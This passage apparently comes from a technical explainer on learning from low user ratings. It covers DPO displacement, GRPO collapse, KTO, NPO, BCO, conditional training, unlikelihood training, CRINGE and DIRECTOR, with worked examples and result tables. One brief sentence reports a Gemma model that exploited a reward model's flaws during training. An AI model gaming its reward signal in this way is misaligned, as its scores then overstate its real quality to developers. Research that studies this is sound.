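| Llama's answer and a new GPT-4 Turbo answer | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
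| Llama's answer and a new GPT-4 Turbo answer | Imitating the chosen answer only | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses either by revising the rejected response or by answering from scratch, but only the from-scratch answers damaged the model under DPO. Training the model to imitate those answers and ignoring the rejected responses worked much better, probably because a new answer differs from the rejected one in many irrelevant ways and DPO trains on all of them. Revisions helped most when the loss also protected the chosen response. With plain DPO, they did worse than pairs of Llama's own answers on the June questions and about as well on the August ones. Pairs of Llama's own answers gave the best result on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers.

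Small edits don't seem to be the main cause of displacement. Pal and colleagues had suspected that pairs differing by only a few edits cause it, but edit distance did not predict displacement when Razin and colleagues tested it. On their CHES measure, two identical responses score zero, a pair with a long rejected response can score much higher, and a pair with very different features scores below zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that log-probabilities changed in very similar ways during training on revisions and on new GPT-4 Turbo answers, although the resulting models differed greatly in quality.

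But their revisions weren't very small. On average, an answer and its revision shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two separate answers from Llama. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about replacing a single number. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses much more local corrections, but trains the model to imitate them. It gives the formula for a DPO version, which would also make the original mistake less likely, but leaves the comparison to future work. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs that the model barely distinguishes as noisy hints about the direction of training, instead of putting them directly into a DPO-style loss.

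A developer may even want the chosen response to become less likely, if it is worse than what the model would write itself. In UltraFeedback, about 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For such data, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use another loss, APO-down, which reduces the probability of both responses but reduces that of the rejected one more. It gave the best results on those pairs. Old ratings present the same problem, because a five-star answer from two years ago may be worse than the current model's.

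*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also changes the probability of related responses in other pairs, and suggested this as a possible cause of displacement. For example, a chosen answer about storing rice could lose probability because the developer rejected a similar answer about pasta.

### Displacement in online reinforcement learning

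DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. Online reinforcement learning uses answers that the model has just written, so the rejected ones are never out of date. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in GRPO, an online method that raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their question and lowers that of the rest.

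Three small models each wrote eight answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. The researchers applied a single GRPO update for one problem, measured how the log-probabilities of its correct answers had changed, then reset the model before the next problem. For some problems, the log-probabilities of the correct answers rose very little or fell. When the researchers left out the part of the update that makes incorrect answers less likely, the log-probabilities of the correct answers to many of these problems rose several times as much.

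The wrong answers to the worst-affected problems were often nearly right. Some had the correct result in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer equally, including the correct steps. But leaving out all wrong answers lowered average performance by 1.3% in a test on one of the models. Deng and colleagues did better by reducing the penalty only on tokens that resemble parts of correct answers.

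The problem can be much worse when the model also uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. At first, scores rose while the probability of correct responses hardly changed. From about step 60, that probability fell slowly while scores kept rising. After about step 120, the probability fell sharply, the updates grew out of control and training collapsed. A developer watching only the scores would have noticed the problem late.

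By training step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses started with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalised that search along with the wrong answer that followed. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when a step in a response becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. This prevented the collapse and improved results relative to ordinary GRPO by 45.2% for a model with 3 billion weights and 37.1% for one with 7 billion. Because training with ordinary GRPO had collapsed, these gains partly reflect how bad the collapse was.

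## Can a model learn from low ratings without pairs?

A log of user ratings may contain thousands of single responses and hardly any pairs. Several training methods need only a prompt, a response and a label of "good" or "bad". *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known of them, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

### How KTO scores one response

KTO starts from the same quantity as DPO, which is the change in a response's log-probability since training began:

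r = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

DPO compares the r of the chosen response with that of the rejected one. KTO has only one response, so it compares r with a baseline z, which measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Good and bad responses have separate losses:

- good response: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z)))
- bad response: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the DPO loss, and β sets how quickly it levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The loss falls when a good response rises above the baseline or a bad one drops below it.

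At the start of training, r and z are both zero, so with weights of 1 every example has a loss of 0.5. Suppose the one-star rice answer later has an r of −18, while z is 2 and β is 0.1. Its loss is then 1 − σ(2), or 0.12. The loss can't go below zero, however far r falls.

In theory, z is the average r of the responses that the current model would write. Sampling those responses is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z from the training data. They take a small batch of examples and match each prompt with the response from the next example, so the question about rice might be matched with a cover letter. They average r over these mismatched examples and replace a negative average with zero. Every example in the batch uses the same z.

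If the model makes a well-rated answer more likely by shifting towards that answer's style on every prompt, the baseline z rises too and the loss hardly improves. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the model therefore has to learn exactly what made the answer good.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. In the theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less the further they already are from that point. In KTO, z is the reference point and σ makes the training loss level off. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text differently from money, so the case for KTO has to rest on experiments.

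### Weights for 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down

If one label is much more common than the other, it can dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_D × number of good responses) / (λ_U × number of bad responses)

is between 1 and 1.5. With 9,000 thumbs-up, 1,000 thumbs-down and λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9. They found this range by experiment and suggest that, on most benchmarks, producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the bad responses more total weight than the good ones, which here means a λ_U above 9.

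A high weight also magnifies the effect of mistaken ratings. If 300 of the 1,000 thumbs-down are undeserved and λ_U is 9, those 300 count as much as 2,700 thumbs-up.

The weights also determine what approval rate a response needs to become more likely. Suppose eight users give an answer a thumbs-up and two give it a thumbs-down. With λ_U at 9, the upward pushes add up to 8 and the downward ones to 18, so the answer becomes less likely despite its 80% approval. The break-even point is 90% approval, which is the average for the whole log, so the weighting works much like subtracting the mean rating. With λ_U at 6, the break-even point is about 86%.

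### How the push fades

How hard KTO pushes a bad response down depends on the slope of its loss, which is λ_U · β · s(1 − s), with s = σ(β(z − r)). With β at 0.1 and z at 2, the last two factors give:

| r | Probability compared with the reference model | s | s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | Far lower | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.550 | 0.248 |
| +50 | Far higher | 0.008 | 0.008 |

With the flipped imitation loss, by contrast, the push on the log-probability always has the same strength.

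At r = −50, the push is about 2% of its initial strength. This limits the damage, because the model gains little by making an already unlikely answer even less likely.

Long responses reach this point sooner because r is a sum over tokens. A 400-token answer reaches an r of −50 once the average token has become 12% less likely, whereas in a ten-token answer the average token has to become about 150 times less likely. KTO could therefore almost stop lowering the probability of the six paragraphs on rice while the model is still likely to write "about two weeks".

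Other examples can also make a low-rated response more likely during training. Suppose many users liked answers that said "three to four days", but one user gave such an answer a thumbs-down by mistake. As the liked answers make this one more likely, r grows and the thumbs-down loses its influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because real feedback contains many errors.

But KTO treats a wrong label and a correct label that is hard to learn the same way. If most users liked a confident answer of "about two weeks" and one food scientist gave it a thumbs-down, KTO would end up ignoring the only correct label. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. With β at 0.01, the push at r = +50 is still 94% as strong as at r = 0, compared with 3% at β = 0.1, but the lower β also restores the influence of wrong labels.

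The resistance to wrong labels also takes time to develop. At the start of training, every response has an r of 0, so a mistaken thumbs-down has its full effect on the model. If the log contains no similar answers with a thumbs-up, nothing counteracts that effect.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, with equal weights, a KTO step favours the majority when people disagree about which of two answers is better. DPO can end up favouring the minority's answer if the reference model gives it a much higher probability than the majority's. With β at 0.1 and a 60% majority, the minority's answer must be more than about 58 times as likely. Favouring the majority helps against random misclicks, but not if most users believe the same falsehood.

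### KTO's results, including with few good examples

To test KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single responses, labelling each chosen response good and each rejected one bad. They call this naive, since a rejected response may be decent. In comparisons by GPT-4, KTO was competitive with DPO on models with 1.4 to 30 billion weights when both methods followed imitation training.

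They also trained a model with 7 billion weights on UltraFeedback and varied the design of the loss. The table shows scores in percent on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with only one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
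| KTO without the baseline z | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with bad responses counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with a push that never fades | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The last version amounts to training the model to imitate the good responses and applying the same loss with its sign flipped to the bad ones. It almost eliminated the model's ability to do the BBH tasks, which is strong evidence that the push away from bad responses needs to fade. Doubling the influence of bad responses also left the BBH score well below its level before KTO.

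In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90% of the good responses and kept all the bad ones, so most bad responses no longer had a good counterpart. They weighted each good response 13.33 times as heavily as each bad one (λ_D = 13.33, λ_U = 1). A Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained this way still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. However, the remaining good responses came from the same dataset as the bad ones, so they probably covered similar prompts, which may not be true of a real log.

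After KTO training on only one response per prompt from another dataset, Mistral-7B won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's own good responses, compared with 60% after DPO training. The KTO model had 72% less training data. The margin of error is almost 4 points on each figure, so this test doesn't establish that KTO was better, but training without pairs doesn't seem to have hurt performance.

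KTO doesn't guarantee that good responses become more likely. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is too high, good and bad responses can both become less likely. *ToolRec* (2026) applies KTO to a narrower task than general chat, recommending queries in on-device assistants based on what the user has typed and the conversation so far.

### Negative preference optimization

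KTO still needs some good responses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, removed them altogether by dropping the chosen response from the DPO loss. They wanted to make models unlearn part of their training data, such as private information. Their loss, NPO, is:

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

As the response's probability approaches zero, NPO's loss also approaches zero and can't fall below it. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to this lower bound.

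NPO's push is the same as that of the flipped imitation loss, multiplied by 2σ(βr). With β at 0.1, this factor is 1 at the start and 0.013 at r = −50, so the push fades much as in KTO. At r = +50, the factor is 1.99, so NPO pushes nearly twice as hard against a bad response that has become more likely. This helps with difficult but correct labels and does more damage with wrong ones.

Unlearning researchers use the term "gradient ascent" for training on the flipped imitation loss. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance the weights move is proportional to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps therefore adds only a roughly fixed distance under NPO.

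They then tested both on TOFU, a benchmark with biographies of 200 invented authors. They took a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion weights that had been trained on all the biographies and tried to make it forget some of them. They counted this as successful if a statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting model and one that was never trained on those biographies.

- With 1% of the authors to forget, gradient ascent did best after six steps, then collapsed.
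- With 5%, only versions of NPO succeeded.
- With 10%, only NPO combined with imitation training on the remaining authors succeeded while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

Gradient ascent often produced gibberish. A developer could stop training before the model collapsed, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when that happened. Imitation training on the remaining authors helped the model forget as well as remember, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training preserved the general form of an answer while NPO removed the specific facts.

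The result is less encouraging for user ratings. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gave fluent answers with the wrong facts. This is a success in unlearning, because a model that had never read the author's biography would also guess. But an assistant trained the same way on the rice answer might give another fluent, wrong answer, such as "about ten days".

Zhang and colleagues also tried training the model to answer "I don't know" to the forgotten questions, either by imitation or with DPO. These models tended to give the same answer to common-sense questions too.

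### Binary classifier optimization

Jung and colleagues, who reweighted bad responses to match the topics of the good ones, also proposed a new loss. Binary classifier optimization (BCO) treats β · r as the score of a classifier that should recognise good responses:

- good response: −log σ(βr − δ)
- bad response: −log σ(δ − βr)

The two losses add up to more than the DPO loss for the same responses, whatever the value of δ. Jung and colleagues conclude that lowering them also tends to lower the DPO loss, although the two responses never have to appear together. The reason is simple algebra. If a is the score of the good response minus δ and b is that of the bad one, the BCO losses add up to the logarithm of

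(1 + e⁻ᵃ)(1 + eᵇ) = 1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵃ + eᵇ

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) trains a model to score good responses above a threshold δ and bad responses below it. For a good response with score g and a bad one with score b, its loss is log(1 + e^(b − g) + e^(δ − g) + e^(b − δ)). The log of the first two terms alone is the loss used by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. The other two terms make BCO's loss larger than DPO's, and the difference is smallest when δ is halfway between g and b. Because rating logs don't pair good responses with bad ones, BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average score of the good responses and that of the bad ones.

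The earlier DPO example had scores of −0.5 and −1.8 and a loss of 0.241. With these scores, the BCO losses add up to 1.127 when δ is zero and 0.840 when δ is −1.15, the midpoint of the scores.

But because δ moves with the scores, BCO, like DPO, doesn't penalise a fall that good and bad responses share.

For a bad response, BCO's push is proportional to σ(βr − δ). With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.2, which corresponds to a z of 2, this is 0.450 at r = 0, 0.005 at r = −50 and 0.992 at r = +50. BCO almost stops pushing once a bad response has become unlikely, but keeps pushing hard against one that has become more likely. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO for developers who want to treat all examples equally, which makes sense only if the labels are reliable.

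They also object to KTO replacing a negative baseline with zero. The average r of the logged responses has to fall as the model moves away from the reference model. They argue that a baseline stuck at zero limits how far the model moves, so it learns too little.

### Learning from good examples, bad examples or both

Abdolmaleki and colleagues keep the flipped imitation loss and restrain it by penalizing distance from the reference model. They measure this distance by averaging log π_ref − log π over responses sampled from the reference model, so reducing it is the same as training the model to imitate those responses.

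The four rice answers show how large β, the strength of this brake, has to be with bad examples alone. The reference model gives "about two weeks" a probability of 0.50, and this is the only answer with a bad label. Its log-probability gets a weight of 0.50β for imitation, minus 1 for the label. If β is below 2, the total is negative and the objective improves without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. From 2 upwards, the objective has a stable solution, in which the probabilities are proportional to the total weights:

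| β | "About two weeks" | "About ten days" | "Three to four days" | "A month" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 33% | 40% | 20% | 7% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Below 2 | No stable solution | | | |

Keeping the model very close to the reference model prevents the squeezing, because the other answers keep their original proportions. But that also means "about ten days" stays twice as likely as the right answer.

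Old responses need a much stronger tie to the reference model. If the reference model gives the low-rated answer a probability of 0.01, β has to be at least 100, which would leave little room to learn from other examples. The exact wording of a real response is far less likely than that, so developers have to find a workable β by trial and error. They also need an accurate measure of the distance between the two models. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues calculate it at each position across the whole vocabulary.

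Their experiments agree with the theory. In simulated tasks such as making a humanoid figure walk, they sampled four actions at a time and labelled two good and two bad. They tried five values of β from 0 to 2:

- Bad examples alone worked only with β above 1.
- Good and bad examples together worked over a wider range, but generally needed β above 0.5 for the best results.

The clearest benefit of bad examples came from a robot that stacks objects. Imitating all 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, gave an average reward of 24. The researchers then labelled the actions in 40,000 of the attempts. Extra training on the good actions raised the reward only to 26, but training to make the bad ones less likely raised it to 77, and doing both raised it to 93. The researchers admit they chose the data to make the effect strong. The labels also came from a model trained on the outcomes of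 all the attempts, so they are probably more accurate than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Bad examples helped language models too. A reward model ranked four responses from Gemma 2B to each prompt, and the researchers labelled the top two good and the bottom two bad. The model learned faster from both kinds together than from either alone. But it also exploited the reward model's flaws soonest, and halfway through training its results became worse in GPT-4's comparisons.

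### Asking for five stars instead of pushing down

A developer can also use low-rated responses without making them less likely. In conditional training, the developer labels each response with its rating and trains the model to imitate all of them. The one-star rice answer becomes an example of what to write after the label "one star". Once the model is in use, the software adds "five stars" to every prompt.

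This method uses an ordinary imitation loss, so it doesn't push probability towards responses that the model already favours but nobody has rated, and the developer doesn't need a reference model. Each of the five ratings can have its own label, so the developer doesn't have to choose a cut-off between high and low ratings.

If the model learned the labels perfectly, asking it for five stars would multiply each answer's probability by the share of raters who gave that answer five stars, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose 80% of users give "three to four days" five stars, and 20% give each wrong answer five stars. The right answer's probability rises from 15% to 41%, and "about two weeks" falls from 50% to 34%. This reweighted distribution is also the target in Abdolmaleki and colleagues' derivation for good labels.

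Conditional training should work best on faults that appear in thousands of rated answers, such as lectures or needless length. The model can learn that these go with one star and avoid them on new prompts. The training can't remove a mistake that users fail to notice, or supply a fact that the model doesn't know. The model can also still produce the bad answers if someone changes the label to "one star", and if it has learned the labels poorly, they may appear under "five stars" too.

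A related method, chain of hindsight, puts a worse and a better answer to the same prompt into one training text and labels each in words. The model can then learn how a bad answer differs from a good one, but the developer again needs two answers for each prompt.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared conditional training with DPO and with a simplified version of PPO that used only +1 and −1 as rewards. DPO and the simplified PPO did at least as well as conditional training at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion weights or more. They also cite an earlier finding by Korbak and colleagues that conditional training did better than unlikelihood training, an early method of lowering the probability of unwanted responses. Together, these results suggest that lowering the probability of such responses is worthwhile only if something limits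 how far it is lowered.

### Which method fits a log of ratings?

The table compares how hard each method pushes against a bad response whose probability has changed, as a share of the push at r = 0. It uses the same settings as before.

| Method | Data needed | Push at r = −50 | Push at r = +50 | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped imitation loss | Bad responses | 100% | 100% | Mainly the model's favourite alternative |
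| KTO | Good and bad responses | 2% | 3% | Likely alternatives, shaped by good responses to other prompts |
| NPO | Bad responses, ideally with other data to preserve | 1% | 199% | Fluent alternatives, right or wrong |
| BCO | Good and bad responses | 1% | 220% | Likely alternatives, shaped by good responses to other prompts |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | Good responses, bad responses or both | 100%, opposed by the tie to the reference model | 100%, opposed by the tie to the reference model | With bad responses alone, the reference model's other answers in their old proportions |
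| Conditional training | Responses with a range of ratings | No push | No push | Answers like those that got high ratings |

The evidence conflicts on whether a method should keep updating the model when r = +50. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO the −log σ curve that BCO uses, KTO's GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. But they kept KTO's own baseline, so this didn't test BCO as a whole.

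Jung and colleagues compared the complete methods on two sets of preference pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge. BCO did about as well as DPO, while KTO generally did worse than DPO. KTO may have been at a disadvantage because the comparison used the same settings for every method, and Ethayarajh and colleagues usually find that KTO needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's.

Jung and colleagues also ran a test closer to real ratings, using HelpSteer2. Most of its prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and annotators scored the responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a 4 as a thumbs-up and 3 or lower as a thumbs-down. For DPO, they paired the two responses to each prompt and left out ties. BCO beat DPO on all four models, which had 3 to 8 billion weights, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

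The single labels may have helped because BCO treats two responses that score 2 and 1 as both bad, while DPO treats the one that scored 2 as the chosen response. But the annotators were asked to score every response, so their labels had much less noise and far fewer gaps than a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users.

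## Can training target the words that were wrong?

The one-star rice answer has 400 tokens, and only about three of them are wrong. KTO, NPO and BCO each compute a single weight for the answer and apply it to all 400 tokens. A developer who trains against 200 answers like this one trains against 80,000 tokens, of which about 600 are wrong.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) defines credit assignment as the problem of distributing a training signal among the decisions that produced it. A large log of rated answers partly solves this problem, because words like "the" and "fridge" also appear in well-rated answers, and training on those makes the words more likely again. But phrasing that appears mostly in low-rated answers becomes less likely even if it wasn't the reason for the low ratings. If the assistant mentions cooling rice quickly only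 in long lectures that users dislike, it may stop giving that advice.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose its most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty for each unwanted token:

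loss = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the unwanted token. The loss is zero when p is zero, so training has a natural place to stop. A gradient step of size h lowers the token's score by h · p, whereas the flipped imitation loss, log p, lowers it by h(1 − p). The table shows both with h = 1:

| Probability of the token | Unlikelihood loss | Fall in score, unlikelihood | Fall in score, flipped imitation |
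|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The two losses have equally strong effects at a probability of 50%, but log p has the stronger effect below that and unlikelihood above it. In the earlier rice example, five steps on log p cut the right answer from 15% to 5.6%. Five steps of unlikelihood training would instead raise it to about 19% and leave "about two weeks" at 11%, although "about ten days" would still gain the most, reaching 64%.

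The drawback, shown in the first row of the table, is that unlikelihood training pushes hardest against tokens with a probability of 99%, which are usually the ones that grammar requires. If a developer applied it to all 400 tokens of the rice answer, it could lower the probability of "the" more than that of "two".

Welleck and colleagues avoided this by penalising only selected tokens. In one version the tokens were words that had already appeared in the text, and in another they were parts of repeated phrases in the model's own output. A simple program can find repeats, but not a false number in an answer about rice.

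Unlike a low-rated answer, their training text also supplied the correct next token, which they made more likely with the ordinary imitation loss. With equal weights on the two losses, the scores of all other tokens rise only if the unwanted token has a probability above 50%.

### CRINGE

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, let the model propose the missing token. For each token in a bad response, their method does the following:

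1. It takes the model's scores for the next token and keeps the k highest, leaving out the bad token.
2. It samples one of these k tokens, choosing likelier ones more often.
3. It compares the sampled token's score, s⁺, with the bad token's score, s⁻, using the loss log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

Suppose the bad token has a score of 2.0 and the sampled one 1.5. The loss is log(1 + e⁰·⁵), or about 0.97. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the bad token's score by 0.62 to 1.38 and raises the sampled token's by the same amount to 2.12. If the bad token had started at 0.5 and the sampled one at 2.0, the loss would have been about 0.20 and each score would have changed by only 0.18, because the gradient shrinks as the bad token falls further behind the sampled one.

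The developer trains on good responses with the imitation loss and adds the CRINGE loss for bad ones, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the bad responses count.

CRINGE gives every bad token a replacement at the same position, but the replacement is only a token that the model finds likely. Suppose the rice answer has reached "it keeps for", and the model gives the bad token "two" a probability of 0.50, "ten" 0.30, the correct token "three" 0.15 and "a" 0.05. With k = 3, the method samples "ten" 60% of the time and "three" only 30%. On average, a step of size 1 raises the score of "ten" by 0.38 and that of "three" by 0.23. This favors "ten" slightly less than the flipped imitation loss does, which raises "ten" by twice as much as "three". But "ten" is also wrong, and nobody has judged it. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the model is already good enough to offer reasonable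 candidates.

The method also doesn't identify which tokens were at fault. If "the" has a score of 10 and the best alternative has 3, the loss is 7 and the push against "the" is almost as strong as it can be. Training on the good responses has to repair that damage.

Adolphs and colleagues partly address the lack of judgement by repeating the process. They train a classifier on the original good and bad labels, use it to label fresh responses from the newly trained model, and then train the model again on those responses. If the model generates "ten days", the classifier can mark it as bad in the second round, provided it has learned enough about rice to recognise the error.

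### DIRECTOR

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) uses only good text to train the model's last layer, or head, which predicts the next token. It adds a second head, trained on responses labelled good or bad, which estimates for every possible next token whether the text would be good or bad with that token added.

When the model writes, the software combines the two:

probability of a token ∝ (language model's probability) × (classifier's probability of "good")^γ

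The developer can change γ after training. At zero, the classifier has no effect. The next table continues the rice example with invented classifier outputs:

| Next word | Language model | Classifier | Combined, γ = 1 | Combined, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 50% | 0.1 | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| "ten" | 30% | 0.5 | 43.5% | 39.8% |
| "three" | 15% | 0.8 | 34.8% | 50.9% |
| "a" | 5% | 0.5 | 7.2% | 6.6% |

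At γ = 2, the right answer, "three", becomes more likely than "ten" because the classifier was trained on well-rated answers containing "three". Without those answers, the classifier would also score "three" at 0.5, and "ten" would stay twice as likely as "three".

The 0.5 for "ten" reflects a problem with the labels. Each position in a rated response has a label only for the token that the assistant wrote, not for the thousands that it didn't. Arora and colleagues trained the classifier's outputs for the unlabelled tokens towards 0.5, which marks them as neither good nor bad. This raised the share of safe replies to toxic messages from 90.3% to 93.3%. The share was 60.7% for the original model with 400 million weights, and 74.6% when a separate classifier picked the best of several replies.

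A star rating labels the whole response, so the classifier gets the same label at every token. It can still learn which tokens are wrong if the fault is common. In answers about rice, "two weeks" would appear mostly in bad answers, while "in the fridge" would appear in both good and bad ones, so only "two weeks" should get a low score. If a fault occurs only once in the log, the classifier can't distinguish the wrong words from the harmless ones around them.

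Adolphs and colleagues object that DIRECTOR changes the model's architecture, which makes it harder to apply to existing models, whereas CRINGE changes only the training loss.

### Comparing kinds of feedback

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) tested which kinds of feedback help most. It used two chatbots from Meta, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about 3 billion weights. Both could search the internet before replying, so a bad reply could result from a poor search query, a useful result that the bot overlooked, or a mistake in writing the reply.

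Crowdworkers asked the bots for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not and described in their own words what was wrong with the bad ones. They also picked the faulty component from a list and corrected its output by writing a better query, selecting the relevant passage or writing a better reply. The conversation then continued from the correction, so one bad reply didn't ruin the rest.

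In the first training set, 48% of the replies had a fault. Crowdworkers attributed 65% of those faults to the search query or the use of the search results. Training that only makes the words in such a reply less likely does not target the step that caused the fault.

Xu and colleagues trained each bot in several ways and had crowdworkers talk to the results. The table shows the percentage of replies that crowdworkers found good and their average rating of a whole conversation, out of 5:

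| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2: good replies | BlenderBot 2: rating | SeeKeR: good replies | SeeKeR: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 3.09 | 49.3 | 3.52 |
| Good/bad labels, reranking | 36.1 | 3.00 | 53.7 | 3.55 |
| Good/bad labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 3.07 | 55.5 | 3.48 |
| Written comments | 37.0 | 3.22 | 51.3 | 3.55 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3 | 3.37 | 52.2 | 3.47 |
| Corrected components | 42.0 | 3.35 | 56.7 | 3.64 |
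| Corrected components and good/bad labels, DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 3.38 | 59.1 | 3.73 |

In reranking, the bot writes several candidate replies and a separate model, trained on the labels, picks the best. This fails if none of the candidates is good. DIRECTOR can steer the reply as the bot writes it, and its share of good replies was just under 2 percentage points higher than reranking's with both bots. The researchers tested statistical significance only against the untrained bots, so part of that lead could be chance. Neither method clearly improved the rating of whole conversations.

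Corrections to individual components helped more than corrected replies alone, especially for SeeKeR, whose search steps can each be trained on their own corrections. With these corrections, the share of SeeKeR's replies with a bad search query fell from 11.9% to 8.6%. Training with DIRECTOR on only good/bad labels lowered it to 10.9%. But crowdworkers also supplied the right query or passage, so the advantage may come as much from the correction itself as from knowing which step was wrong.

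The good/bad labels did surprisingly well for feedback that takes so little effort to give. With these labels alone, DIRECTOR beat training on corrected replies for SeeKeR but did worse for BlenderBot 2.

These results all come from small models that failed far more often than current assistants, and the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger models. The crowdworkers were also paid to give feedback on every reply. Xu and colleagues warn that asking ordinary users for such detailed feedback could discourage them from using the product.

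### BlenderBot 3 and real thumbs

Meta used the same corrections to help train BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion weights. Shuster, Xu and colleagues report in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that crowdworkers rated 64.8% of its replies good in the same kind of test, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, the language model Meta built it from, when given a few examples in its prompt. Feedback on small bots can therefore help a model more than 50 times as large, but BlenderBot 3 also learned from many other dialogue datasets, which probably account for some of the gain. The released version used the component corrections but not DIRECTOR.

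On BlenderBot 3's public website, a user who clicked thumbs-down could choose a reason, such as "off topic", "nonsensical or incorrect" or "rude". This takes one more click and separates a false answer from an offensive one, but it doesn't show which words were at fault. In early data, about 3% of the large model's messages got a thumbs-down. For the 3-billion-weight version, 79% of the messages that users disliked were also disliked by at least one of three crowdworkers, which is a lenient test of agreement.

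Adolphs and colleagues tested CRINGE on the crowdworkers' good/bad labels, starting from BlenderBot 2. They measured F1, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words a reply shares with one that a human wrote:

| Method | F1, all test conversations | F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| Reranking | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| DIRECTOR, both heads trained on the data | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.5 | 18.5 |
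| CRINGE, one round | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 17.8 | 17.8 |

CRINGE's sampled replacements improved F1 by only 0.3 points over unlikelihood training, and not at all on new topics. F1 is also a crude measure, since a good reply can use quite different words from the human's.

The gap was much wider on toxic messages, where 86.7% of replies were safe after unlikelihood training, 94.5% after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after repeated rounds. The same classifier labelled responses during the repeated rounds and scored the final model, which favours the last figure. However, a second, independent safety test also showed strong results. CRINGE may work well on toxicity because most of the likely alternatives to an insult are harmless, whereas most of the alternatives to a wrong number are also wrong.

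CRINGE helped much less when the ratings came from the public. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used it to train a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. A reward model classified 85.1% of the chatbot's replies as good, up from 83.3%, but the chatbot's F1 score fell from 16.5 to 15.2.

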